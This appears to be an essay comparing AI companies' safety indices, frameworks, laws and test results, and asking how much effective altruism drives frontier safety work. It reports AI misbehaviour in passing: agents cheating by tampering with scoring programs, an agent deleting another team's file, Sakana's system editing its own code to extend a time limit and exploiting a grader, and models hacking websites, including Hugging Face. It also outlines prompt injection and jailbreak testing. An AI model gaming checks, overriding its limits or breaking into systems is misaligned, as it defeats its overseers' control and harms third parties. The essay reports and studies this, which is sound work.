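The most detailed public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table leaves out Mistral, the only European company, and takes the earlier scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

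| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | not graded | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |

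The index covers only two of the six companies with few EA ties, Meta and xAI, and omits Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere. Meta's score is about half of Anthropic's, and xAI's is about a quarter. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework but criticised a non-disparagement agreement that Meta had enforced against a critic. Like the three leaders, Meta has weakened its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI, now called SpaceXAI, that links a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. Even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+ for their plans to keep control of far more capable systems.

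The institute has ties of its own. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Anthropic came first in the institute's assessment. But Elon Musk was one of the institute's biggest early donors, and his company failed it. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, who runs a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy helped to launch, and Yi Zeng, who leads a safety institute in Beijing.

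The choice of indicators is a bigger problem for this comparison than the donors. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Both are easier for a company full of people from the same circles. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly.

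### Do the models behave differently?

The security company Gray Swan avoids the disclosure problem by testing the models itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each version five times.

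| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which fits the idea that companies with more EA ties build better-behaved models. But the cheating rates of the two Google models differ almost eightfold, and company culture can't explain a difference within one company. The Flash model belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line and to an older generation than Neon. Rates also vary within Anthropic, where Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, less than a third of the rate for Opus 5.

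The samples are so small that Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the leading models therefore means little, but the gap between them and Grok is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private tests to developers, and one of its founders is on the board of OpenAI, whose model came first.

Other tests rank the developers differently. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese account gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for OpenAI's three models and 7.8% to 9.1% for Anthropic's two (茄子, 2026). The institute thought cheating depended a good deal on how a developer trained a model, not only on how capable the model was. Google's newest models were also among the strongest in Gray Swan's test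 of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of those attacks succeeded within 15 tries.

### Do two companies carry the American average?

In a July 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution about his trip to China, Nathan Labenz conceded that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, but argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the difference. By a generous count, each country has ten to twelve companies at or near the frontier. Without OpenAI and Anthropic in the American group, Labenz said, "a lot of the safety differential that gets reported would disappear", and the remaining American companies would have a "pretty slim edge". He thought Google was a little ahead of the rest, and that OpenAI and Anthropic matter even more if the average is weighted by usage.

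One of Labenz's two sources was Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to prompt into breaking their rules, Gemini and Grok much easier, and Chinese models easier still. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers got Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to break their rules for under $300 each, but did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

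His other source was a risk monitor run by Concordia AI in Beijing. It gives 47 models a capability score and a safety score, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia plots one score against the other and draws a diagonal line to mark where safety keeps pace with capability. Closed models, mostly American, sit on the line or slightly above it. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and tend to fall below it. Labenz admitted he had not checked what the scores mean in practice.

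The monitor supports the first half of his argument better than the second. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the monitor's first edition, from 2025, only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 points on every safeguard test. But the chart Labenz relied on compares closed models with open ones, so it can't separate the effect of a company's country from the effect of how it releases its models. It also doesn't show how Google, Meta and xAI alone compare with the Chinese companies. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled.

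In the AI Safety Index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the American average drops to 1.33 and the gap shrinks by 44%, to 0.59. Removing Google DeepMind as well leaves only Meta and xAI and cuts the gap to about 0.25, less than a quarter of the original. By this measure, most of the American lead comes from three companies.

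xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, mainly because it did worse on current harms. But all five American companies, including xAI, got better grades than all three Chinese companies for risk assessment and for safety frameworks, which matter for catastrophic risk. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices.

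Gray Swan's cheating test fits Labenz's argument better. Results for American companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, although Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than all of them. So these American companies overlap with the Chinese ones in how their models behave, but are further ahead in what they test for and promise in writing.

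Tests can also make Chinese companies look worse than they are. Labenz watched Chinese apps begin to answer sensitive questions and then delete the answers, because a separate program had cut the model off. A test of the downloaded model would miss that protection, so Concordia tests through the company's own service where it can. But someone outside China who downloads the weights gets only the model, so a test of the model alone is the relevant one for them. Anthropic sponsors Labenz's show and does very well in his comparison, but the independent tests mostly show the same companies in the lead.

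### Is it effective altruism, or something else?

Among the five American companies in the index, EA ties predict the top of the ranking well. Anthropic has the most ties and comes first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI behind them. xAI fits the pattern poorly because it scores half as much as Meta, even though Musk feared AI catastrophe before almost any other technology executive, funded the Future of Life Institute and took on Hendrycks as an adviser. Meta had no such history. A leader's fear of catastrophe and a few connections are evidently not enough if the company doesn't hire people to do safety work.

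Capability fits the ranking almost as well, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have the strongest models. They meet new dangers first, and governments watch them more closely. *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A company a year behind can reason that nothing terrible happened when others released similar models. Labenz thinks Meta reasoned this way about its Llama models, and that Chinese start-ups do now. Two cases fit this explanation less well. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, when its best model was weaker than GPT-4. xAI's Grok 4 was among the strongest models on many tests when it was released in July 2025, but xAI didn't publish a safety report until a month later.

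Company size explains less, since Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia were all far larger than Anthropic when it wrote that policy. Large companies have more to lose from a scandal, and Labenz had the impression that China's big technology companies did more safety work than its start-ups. The index doesn't support that impression, since Z.ai, a start-up until recently, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87.

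Customer demand explains which risks companies work on better than it explains how much safety work they do. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts wants proof that nobody can hijack the agent, so Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have reason to study prompt injection. Cohere sells almost entirely to businesses and governments, and its framework concentrates on harms that those buyers would notice. In 2023 its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed talk of human extinction, so his views and his customers' needs both favor that focus.

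There are too few companies to separate these explanations. If three of the five American companies share a trait that has nothing to do with safety, there is a one in ten chance that they are exactly the top three, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five. With five such traits, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. EA ties and capability are even harder to separate because the same three companies lead on both, and testing more models from those companies wouldn't help.

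The companies are not independent cases either. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, Microsoft relied on OpenAI, and xAI uses a benchmark from an EA-funded group. Some safety work that seems to involve no EA people or money therefore depends on them indirectly.

Changes within a single company are somewhat better evidence, because its history and most of its circumstances stay the same. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, xAI's score nearly halved, while Meta's rose by a quarter. Neither company gained or lost an obvious EA connection large enough to explain this, although Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of AI catastrophe, left around the end of 2025. Both companies faced approaching deadlines under the same American and European laws, so the difference between them probably came from their leaders' choices.

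## What do labs in Europe, Japan and South Korea do about frontier risk?

Labs in continental Europe, Japan and South Korea do less about severe AI risks than the leading American developers, and much of what they do began after a summit or a law. They are a useful second comparison group because they have capable engineers, work in democracies and, in most cases, have few effective altruists. Anyone there can start a charity or criticise an AI company, so censorship cannot explain why these labs do less. However, their models are weaker than the best American ones, which may be reason enough for them to worry less.

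### Naver's framework

Naver runs South Korea's main search engine and trains a family of models called HyperCLOVA X. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, as did Samsung, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). The list of signatories in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not include LG, Aleph Alpha or any Japanese company. On 17 June 2024, Naver announced its own AI Safety Framework, which Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described as South Korea's first.

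Naver (2024) divided the dangers into two kinds. It defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and it gave biochemical weapons as its main example of misuse. For loss of control, Naver set a timetable. It would evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, with computing power as a rough guide to performance. For misuse, it used a grid:

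| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system | Deploy, then monitor | Hold back until safeguards are in place |
| Special-purpose system | Authorised users only | Do not deploy |

A public chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent would belong in the top right box.

Naver's testing timetable looks borrowed from Google DeepMind. In its first framework, published a month before Naver's, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold increase and the same three months. Naver is unlikely to have arrived at both of Google's numbers independently, so even its framework, which has no obvious EA involvement, was probably influenced by the approach that METR and Anthropic started.

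Naver left out the most important part of that pattern. Anthropic's policy at the time tied particular dangerous abilities to particular safeguards, and required a pause if those weren't ready. Naver's sixfold rise only triggers another evaluation. The framework doesn't name any ability that would signal a loss of control, or commit Naver to doing anything if it found one. The misuse grid does have consequences, but Naver didn't say how to judge the need for safeguards. The grid also covers only deployment, so it wouldn't stop Naver from training a dangerous model.

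Even so, the 2024 framework gave more weight to catastrophic risks than its replacement does. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, mentions neither loss of control nor weapons. It sorts risks by who could be harmed (users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). Naver says safety now depends on how a whole service behaves, because its services combine several models, some of them from other companies. That is a sensible reason to add checks on services, but it doesn't explain why Naver dropped the older risks.

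Naver is better organized to carry out the new rules. It set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and its board has the final say on safety.

### LG and Samsung

LG AI Research, which makes the EXAONE models, does more testing than Naver describes. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) lists 226 risks, including 60 that arise from Korean history and politics and 36 "future" risks, one of which is loss of AI control. LG wrote five criteria for each risk, and a model's answer must meet all five to pass. Staff and outside specialists attack the models in six languages, sometimes leading them towards a harmful answer over several turns. LG uses the failures in further training.

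Because this method tests a model's answers, it can show whether EXAONE refuses to help someone disable an AI system's safeguards, but not whether EXAONE itself could evade control. LG's reviews of its own projects are even further from frontier safety work. In 2025 LG reviewed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks, 60% of which concerned data, such as copyright or unrepresentative samples. The safety research in the report covers topics such as deepfake detection, fairness and false statements about videos.

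Samsung has also published a framework, the *AI Safety Framework*, but it is about AI that runs on phones and household devices. The company checks models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness and has a red team attack them. The framework doesn't set the thresholds for severe risks that the Seoul commitments required.

Samsung's *AI Ethics* nevertheless says that it had fulfilled its "Seoul AI Business Pledge" by the Paris summit in February 2025, partly by announcing the framework. That pledge was separate and looser. According to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, its signatories, which included LG and Naver, promised to cooperate with AI safety institutes and help people identify AI-generated content. Samsung may well have kept that pledge, but its framework covers phones and does not fulfil the other pledge. METR lists Naver among the twelve developers with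 published frontier safety policies, but not Samsung or LG.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, in Paris, is the strongest lab in this group. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence and compared the idea to creating God. He would therefore have little reason to test for loss of control to such a system.

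Mistral signed the same commitments as Naver but is also missing from METR's list. It may still have a framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which lets a company submit a framework to regulators without publishing all of it. Aleph Alpha signed the code too. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

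Mistral released a preview of its newest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and waited until later that month to release the weights. In between, security companies, other vetted partners and state authorities attacked a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. This was a real outside test of a severe risk, done while Mistral could still decide not to release the weights.

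But Mistral also advertises that the model will do security work that other models refuse. One test requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Both defenders and attackers need to reproduce flaws. Mistral reports that the final model refuses 96.6% of plainly malicious cyber requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

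Mistral also makes Shieldstral, a free filter for harmful text and images (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*), but such filters mostly do content moderation. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security tests, reported that two older Mistral models, both called Pixtral, were 18 to 40 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

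In 2024 Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, stopped trying to compete on the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. It has published research on tracing which parts of an input led to a model's answer. Connor Leahy worked there before he co-founded the London alignment company Conjecture.

### Japanese labs

Most Japanese developers are much further from the frontier. In October 2025 NTT, the former telephone monopoly, released tsuzumi 2, a model with about 30 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics chip. Preferred Networks trains the PLaMo models, which specialise in Japanese. Neither company is on METR's list. In February 2025 both joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising to complete a questionnaire about how they identify and manage AI risks. The questionnaire is run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and grew out of the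 Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023 when it led the G7.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, found its systems misbehaving during work that wasn't about safety. In 2024 it built The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research automatically. In some runs the system hit a time limit and tried to edit its own code to extend the limit. Sakana reported this in its paper and recommended running such systems in a sealed environment. The next year, another Sakana system got high scores by exploiting a flaw in the program that graded it, and Sakana had to correct its published results.

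These episodes are small, but they support the view that engineers will discover such problems through their own work. Sakana didn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to see that a cheating system had ruined its results. But it would have had less reason to look for a system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards.

### Effective altruists in the same cities

Some of these labs have effective altruists nearby. London has by far the most, with Apollo Research, several training programmes, and EA-linked staff at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Paris has SaferAI, which Jaan Tallinn funds, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which grew out of a student movement with EA ties. Berlin has Effektiv Spenden, one of METR's donors. Tokyo has a small discussion group, AI Safety Tokyo, and has hosted a technical AI safety conference.

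Paris is the most informative case. EA-linked groups criticise AI companies, advise officials and train students in Mistral's home city, but they have not made Mistral resemble Anthropic. In London, by contrast, effective altruists and their associates took jobs inside DeepMind, where a founder already wanted safety research. EA's influence, if it has any, seems to come mainly through the people a company hires. An EA group in Beijing without members inside the labs might therefore achieve as little as the Paris groups have at Mistral.

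### What the state supplies

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires AI companies to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to set up a system for handling safety incidents. These duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree.

No Korean lab is likely to be near it. Training a model takes roughly

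C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. LG's largest model, K-EXAONE 2.0, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold only after about 450 trillion tokens. With 20 trillion tokens, a more typical amount, it would reach about 4% of the threshold.

The Act therefore affects Korean companies mostly through its rules on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending. Naver's new framework takes its category of high-risk services directly from those rules. The law gave Naver a reason to classify its services by use, but not to keep looking for loss of control. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

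Japan's and South Korea's safety institutes do more on severe risks. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. The institute has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI, but it cannot force a company to submit a model. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research centre. The country has since tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the local internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* calls this the country's first such evaluation.

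The Korean institute also worked with the American company Scale AI on *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,235 tasks designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Of these, 496 are new and 739 are adapted from an earlier benchmark, FORTRESS. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons are the subject of 389 tasks. Each answer is checked against a list of up to seven harmful details, worth one, two or three points each depending on severity. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns, so an answer containing only one three-point detail from a six-point list scores 50%. A safe refusal scores zero. Each task also has a harmless version, to check whether a model simply refuses everything.

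The tasks are in English and Korean, and many have both American and South Korean settings. The team expected requests with Korean settings to get past safeguards built for Americans. Instead, models generally gave less harmful help when the request was in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe. Few American companies would have thought to build this test, and the institute didn't need EA money to build it.

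Most of the actions so far followed a government event closely:

| Action | Date | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's safety institute | February 2024 | British AI safety summit, November 2023 |
| Naver's first framework | June 2024 | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| South Korea's safety institute | November 2024 | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| Samsung's framework | around February 2025 | Seoul promises, due at the Paris summit that month |
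| Japanese companies' promise to report to the OECD | February 2025 | Hiroshima process, 2023 |
| LG's AI Safety Task Force | 2025 | Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, December 2024 |
| Naver's AI Safety Center | March 2026 | The Act came into force, January 2026 |

Naver had ethics principles in 2021 and LG in 2022, but these concerned fairness and transparency. Both companies began to write about loss of control only after governments had raised it, though timing alone does not prove that the summits and the law caused the change. EA also has some indirect influence here, since EA-linked people helped staff the British taskforce that later served as a model for other countries' institutes.

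### Comparing labs of similar capability

Labs in Europe, Japan and South Korea handle frontier risk more like Chinese developers than like Anthropic. We would expect this if frontier safety work depends on effective altruist people and money, but also if companies start testing for catastrophic risks only when their models seem able to cause a catastrophe. A fairer comparison is between two labs whose models were about equally capable at the same date. Mistral Large 4 and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai in Beijing, come close to meeting that condition. All the figures below come from Mistral, though outside groups ran the capability tests.

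| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 41% | 40% |
| Finding and fixing security flaws | 51% | 36% |
| Refusing harmful cyber requests | 97% | 87% |

The two models are nearly equal at coding. Mistral's is better at security work, so Mistral had more reason to test for hacking. Mistral's model also refuses harmful requests more often, but that is weak evidence of a difference between countries, because refusal rates vary widely among Chinese models. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, refused 94% of the requests, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. Google's open model Gemma refused 84%, a lower rate than two of the three Chinese models, although Google has a large safety team with many EA ties.

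Mistral and Z.ai also have similar policies. Both promised a framework at Seoul, and neither is on METR's list. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed a framework for each of the five American companies it covered, but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Mistral does, however, run tests with security companies and state authorities. On this evidence, Mistral, a French lab with few EA ties, does a little more than a Chinese lab at the same level and much less than Anthropic.

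LG AI Research's results show how easily safety scores can mislead. *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* compares LG's new model with GLM-5.1, which is almost exactly the same size. GLM-5.1 did better on 18 of the 22 capability tests, but LG's model scored higher on both safety tests, with 99.8 to 69.3 on LG's own benchmark and 89.5 to 73.2 on ROK-FORTRESS. LG's previous model had scored only 60.9 on ROK-FORTRESS, below GLM-5.1. The new model came out on 31 July, about two months after ROK-FORTRESS, so LG may have trained it with that test in mind. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 86.1 on ROK-FORTRESS, nearly as high as LG's new model.

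Neither pair includes a lab with strong EA ties, so neither can separate the effect of lacking EA ties from the effect of being behind the frontier. Comparing labs at times when their models were similarly capable can help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and about 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 68.2% and 82.2%. Different test conditions could account for a few points, but LG in July 2026 was roughly where Anthropic had been in May 2025.

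At that point, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make one. LG released its model's weights for anyone to use and modify. So distance from the frontier cannot be the whole explanation, unless it means how far a model is behind the best rival rather than how far it is from a dangerous level of ability.

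LG could fairly reply that it added little danger, because people could already download GLM-5.1, which was more capable and refused less often. Z.ai could say much the same about DeepSeek. The argument is reasonable for each company alone, but it gives none of them a reason to test before release. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when its models trailed GPT-4, but it wrote its safety policy anyway. This is some evidence that leaders' beliefs matter as well as a company's position in the race, though Anthropic's leaders could have held theirs without EA.

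## What would push companies to do safety work without effective altruism?

Without effective altruism, companies would still have many reasons to make AI safer. They lose sales when their models are unhelpful, get bad press when their models embarrass them, and face lawsuits and investigations when their models cause harm. Three American states and the EU have also passed laws that cover catastrophic risk. These pressures would have produced a good deal of safety work on their own, but before 2025 they gave companies little reason to check whether a model was deceiving them.

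### Better products and bad headlines

A language model first learns only to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank answers written by models, then used this data to train GPT-3 with RLHF, which Christiano and others had developed five years earlier. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

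The improvement also took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF used less than 2% of what had gone into training GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers in January 2022. Some of the researchers had EA ties, but any company that saw these results would have wanted the method.

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers align it, and warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high tax. They found that RLHF had a low one. But InstructGPT, the model they trained with RLHF, usually did what users asked even when the result could be harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Customers pay for models that do what they ask, so product quality alone gives a company little reason to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

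Bad publicity gives companies some reason to do safety work. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users soon got it to post racist messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised. In February 2023 the company's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed very long conversations and limited each one to five exchanges.

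Microsoft reacted quickly both times, but only after the damage, and its experience with Tay did not prevent the trouble with Bing. Shortening Bing's conversations also ended the headlines without anyone having to find out why the model had behaved that way.

### Customers and courts

Business customers can demand safeguards before they buy. In spring 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses, with encryption and a promise not to train on their data. American federal agencies generally require a cloud service to pass a government security review called FedRAMP. A contract can specify who may see the data, how often the service may fail and who pays after a break-in. A useful clause about a model's hidden goals is much harder to write, because neither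 side can check whether the supplier has complied.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to its users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it along with several similar cases. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later.

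State governments have also put legal pressure on OpenAI. In June, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several states were investigating the company, which had just filed to sell shares to the public. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI also faces "a litany of lawsuits".

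All these cases concern harm to individual users, which mostly falls outside frontier safety work. Liability is a weaker deterrent for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and its shareholders have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Also, nobody can sue over a deceptive model that has not yet hurt anyone.

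Legislators could weaken liability further. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill was introduced in February and is separate from the law described below.

### The Federal Trade Commission

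The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI law because it already has power over companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. It has been examining ChatGPT on that basis since 2023, according to Claims Journal (2025). In *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, Lennett (2025) describes a wider study of seven companies, including Meta, Alphabet and xAI.

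On 14 October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. The subpoenas followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. A week earlier, a White House group co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and fix the cause.

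This is good evidence that officials will press companies about misbehaving models without prompting from effective altruists, once the misbehaviour is public. But the pressure came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. And because the FTC's power is over misleading claims, a company that publishes long safety reports gives it more statements to check than a company that says nothing, so the legally safest response may be to publish less.

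### What the law now requires

Laws that require disclosure can remove that advantage. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required disclosure from "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The fullest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

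A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

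New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Legislators passed a tougher version in 2025, then replaced much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final act gives developers less time to report incidents than California does and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to administer the law, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

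Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor. The EU's AI Act covers more models, since its threshold for "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

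| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
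| Outside checks | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider the risks of weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act.

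The American laws let companies set their own standards. SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company could therefore comply easily with a vague framework. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The EU, by contrast, could in theory fine Alphabet about $10 billion based on its 2024 revenue.

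Even so, a company can no longer quietly abandon its safety framework, as it could when frameworks were voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states.

### Who wrote the laws and who backed them?

The American campaign began with SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, got the idea after attending discussions about AI in San Francisco, according to a New York Times report quoted in *SB 1047 our side of the story*. That post appeared on Astral Codex Ten, a rationalist blog that supported the bill. The blogger adds that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to Wiener.

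Three groups sponsored the bill:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's center, which had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.
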